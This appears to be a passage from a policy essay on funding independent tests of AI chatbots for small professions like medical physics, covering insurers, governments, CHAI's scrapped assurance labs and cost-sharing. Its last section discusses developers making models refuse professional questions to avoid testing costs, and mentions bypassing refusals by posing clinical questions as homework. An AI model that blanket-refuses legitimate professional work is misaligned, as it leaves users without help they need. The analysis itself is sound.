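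Thousands of imaging facilities already sent data to the ACR's other registries, on subjects such as radiation dose and mammography, so many hospitals had the necessary connections. Imaging software also produces a result for every scan, which a registry can collect automatically, whereas medical physicists who use free chatbots leave no such record. Even in imaging, comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report won't reveal a fracture that both missed.

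A smaller profession could still pool its money. Australia and New Zealand have 700 or so medical physicists, so a test of 300 answers would cost about $32 per physicist, which their professional college could collect with its annual fees. Physicists who aren't members would benefit without paying. The college could show the results only to those who contribute, much as Assess-AI requires a hospital to send data before it can compare itself with others. That would protect the college's income, but patients at hospitals that didn't see the results would remain exposed to a mistake the college knew about. Because the amount is only $32 per physicist, the college would probably do better to publish the results and accept that some who benefit won't pay.

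Tests from a professional body also have more influence. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes LatamBoard, an open platform that invites Latin American universities, companies and professional groups to contribute benchmarks. The paper says a healthcare benchmark needs the profession's authority to influence what hospitals buy, and that the region's institutions have not yet organised to provide it. An open platform makes tests easier to share, but the experts who write them still need time or pay.

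### Insurers

An insurer could charge professionals less if they use a model that has passed a test. It would have a reason to insist on a strict test, because it would lose money if an easy one let bad models through. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that a start-up called AIUC has raised $40 million for a scheme that combines a safety standard for AI agents with insurance. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, writes that the insurance premium then serves as the audit.

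Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and small fields produce very few. If one medical physicist in 1,000 caused a claim each year, the 700 in Australia and New Zealand would produce 0.7 claims a year. A count of N claims varies by chance by about √N, so an insurer would need around 100 claims to know the rate to within 20% either way. That would take 143 years, and finding out whether physicists with tested models cause fewer claims would take even longer. Many errors also never lead to a claim, since a patient with a 3% overdose usually can't prove that it caused an injury, and insurers gain little by preventing errors they don't pay for.

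Insurers can set prices without a long record by relying on engineering evidence and judgment. For a chatbot, that evidence would have to come from tests. Insurers could therefore help spread the use of tested models, but they are unlikely to pay for the first test in a small field.

Insurers have one reason of their own to want tests. If a popular model leaves out the distance factor, the same mistake can reach every hospital that uses the model, and the claims may arrive together. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports research from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that found AI losses can be linked even when clients use different providers. Running the same questions on several models would show which mistakes they share.

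The insurance market is still working out where AI belongs. Policies written specifically for AI are gaining ground, but much of the risk still falls under several older kinds of cover, according to Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*

### Governments

Governments can solve the free-rider problem by paying for tests out of taxes. Esposito and Zhang favour sustained public or quasi-public funding, and they expect the cost to rise. In their model, a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best AI systems can manage, because questions that every system answers correctly no longer separate them. Writing harder questions takes rarer experts. Their data cover more than 1,000 professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks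 and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more. Because micro1 supplies such experts, it benefits if people believe they are scarce.

The argument about rising costs applies better to ranking the best models than to checking whether a model is safe enough. A question about the distance factor is easy for GPT-6 Astra and doesn't help distinguish it from other leading models, but the same question exposed a serious weakness in Claude Sonnet 5.5. A small profession mostly needs new versions of routine questions, which its ordinary members can write. A government could pay for a first test of 300 answers in each of 100 small fields for $2.25 million.

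A government that paid for testing might not choose small fields. Government institutes that test AI concentrate on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, which could harm far more people than a wrong dose. Health agencies may also have other priorities. The US National Institutes of Health worked with the non-profit MITRE on a pilot AI assurance lab, but NIH describes the lab's purpose as assessing and improving assurance in research, not in the daily work of hospitals.

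Obermeyer (2025) proposed to Congress that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, pay for AI according to the savings and improvements in care it produces. Developers would then have a reason to show that their products work. The proposal would do little for physicists who use free chatbots, because nobody bills Medicare for those conversations.

### CHAI's assurance labs

The most ambitious attempt to share the cost of testing in American healthcare failed before it properly started. In December 2023, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* proposed a public-private partnership whose labs would test medical AI and share the results widely. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) took up the idea. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, promoted a national network of about 30 labs, and the Biden administration supported it.

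Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo and Stanford, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement described in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. If that was the total, it would have paid for only five 3,000-answer tests at the price used earlier, even if CHAI had spent all of it on testing.

At the October 2024 meeting, members still disagreed about who the labs' customers would be. They also thought that a lab that spent the time and money to become expert in one kind of algorithm would probably not attract enough business to survive, which matters a great deal to small specialties.

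CHAI dropped the labs in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals were more interested in monitoring AI once it was in use than in testing it before they bought it. One of the country's richest hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A federally funded revival became unlikely in October 2025, when two senior health officials in the Trump administration accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and wrote that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

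Smaller projects have followed, but not for small specialties. CHAI announced a partnership in which two medical schools supplied data for testing heart failure algorithms. The American Heart Association (AHA) launched its own lab with the data company Dandelion Health and hopes that the association's long history will make hospitals trust the results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AHA unveils AI Assessment Lab to validate models for heart health*. In July 2026 the lab reported that one company's algorithm may detect a type of heart failure earlier than standard care (American Society of Echocardiography's *AHA AI Assessment Lab Report Finds Ultromics EchoGo Heart Failure May Identify* (2026)). The CHAI project covers heart failure, and the AHA lab covers heart disease and stroke. These conditions all affect millions of Americans, and both projects test products with a stated medical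 purpose.

### Splitting the work

Developers could pay for the tests, since they have the money and can change the models. Professional bodies could write the questions, since they know what to ask, and an independent organisation could run the tests. For radiotherapy, physicists would write questions that resemble their daily work, including some with a missing depth or an unclear calibration set-up. The independent organisation would put these questions to every model on offer, including the one free users get, and publish the mistakes by type as well as the overall score.

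Money from developers can bias an evaluator who hopes for more of it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions minimum conditions proposed by a group of outside evaluators, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw. In a small field, the simplest protection would be for developers to pay into a common fund before anyone knows the results and to have no say in who runs the test.

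The questions would have to stay secret, as Nusrat's do. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the methods and the evaluators' qualifications while protecting the questions in use. But secrecy doesn't ensure that a test measures the right things. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market and found that keeping questions and their weighting private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. Physicists would still have to decide, for instance, how much a missing distance factor should count compared with a badly worded explanation.

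CHAI's members discussed splitting the cost of testing between buyer and developer, with the developer's share growing over time. Some objected that developers would raise their prices to cover it. For small fields, that is hardly a drawback, because the main reason to charge developers is to spread the cost over millions of users.

Getting developers to contribute is harder. Large hospital groups could require it in their contracts, but no hospital contract covers a physicist's free account. Governments could charge developers a small fee for each major model and let professional bodies apply for the money, with priority for fields where errors do the most harm and colleagues are least likely to catch them. This is probably the best way to reach small professions, though the American government currently seems unlikely to impose such a fee.

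### When developers refuse to answer

A duty to test could also leave small professions worse off. Suppose a developer must test its model before letting it answer radiotherapy questions, and the test costs more than all 700 physicists would pay the developer in a year. The cheapest way to comply is then to have the model refuse those questions.

New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) shows how a law might push developers in this direction. It would create liability for damage caused by chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals". In practice it would restrict any "substantive" answer that only a licensed person may give, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, and telling users that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. The law firm Dechert lists engineers among the professions covered,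 along with lawyers and physicians. In July 2026 the bill was with the Senate's Rules Committee.

Bloomberg Government's commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot with an invented bar number is a real danger to consumers, but objects that New York's bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. A cautious company would probably refuse borderline questions. The bill targets whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, but exempts developers that only license the technology to others. A hospital that built a carefully tested tool on a licensed model could therefore be liable when the model's developer was not.

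How much harm a refusal does depends on what the user would do without the chatbot. The isolated family doctor from the earlier example handles 70 of 100 unfamiliar cases correctly alone. If the tool is right in 90, blocking it means that 20 more patients get the wrong treatment. If it is right in only 60, blocking it means that ten fewer do. Suppose nobody has tested the tool, and the doctor thinks it has a probability q of being right in 90 cases and otherwise is right in 60. Following its advice helps more patients on average when 20q is greater than 10(1 − q), or when q is above one third. So the doctor could reasonably use a tool that is more likely than not to do worse than the doctor alone, because the possible gain is twice the possible loss.

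The same reasoning gives a different answer for a physicist whose hospital has proper software for checking monitor units and a colleague who can repeat the calculation. That physicist loses very little if the chatbot refuses, and an untested answer could still do harm. A rule that treats the two alike will be too strict for the doctor or too lax for the physicist.

Refusals are also easy to get around. A physicist can leave out the patient and present the question as a homework problem. The chatbot would then give the same number, perhaps without the warning it would have added to a clinical question.

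Developers could instead tell users which professional tests a model has taken and how it did, and say plainly when nobody has tested it on the kind of question they are asking. This would cost far less than a test and would leave the isolated doctor with some help. The doctor still wouldn't know how often the tool is right, so someone would still have to pay for testing.
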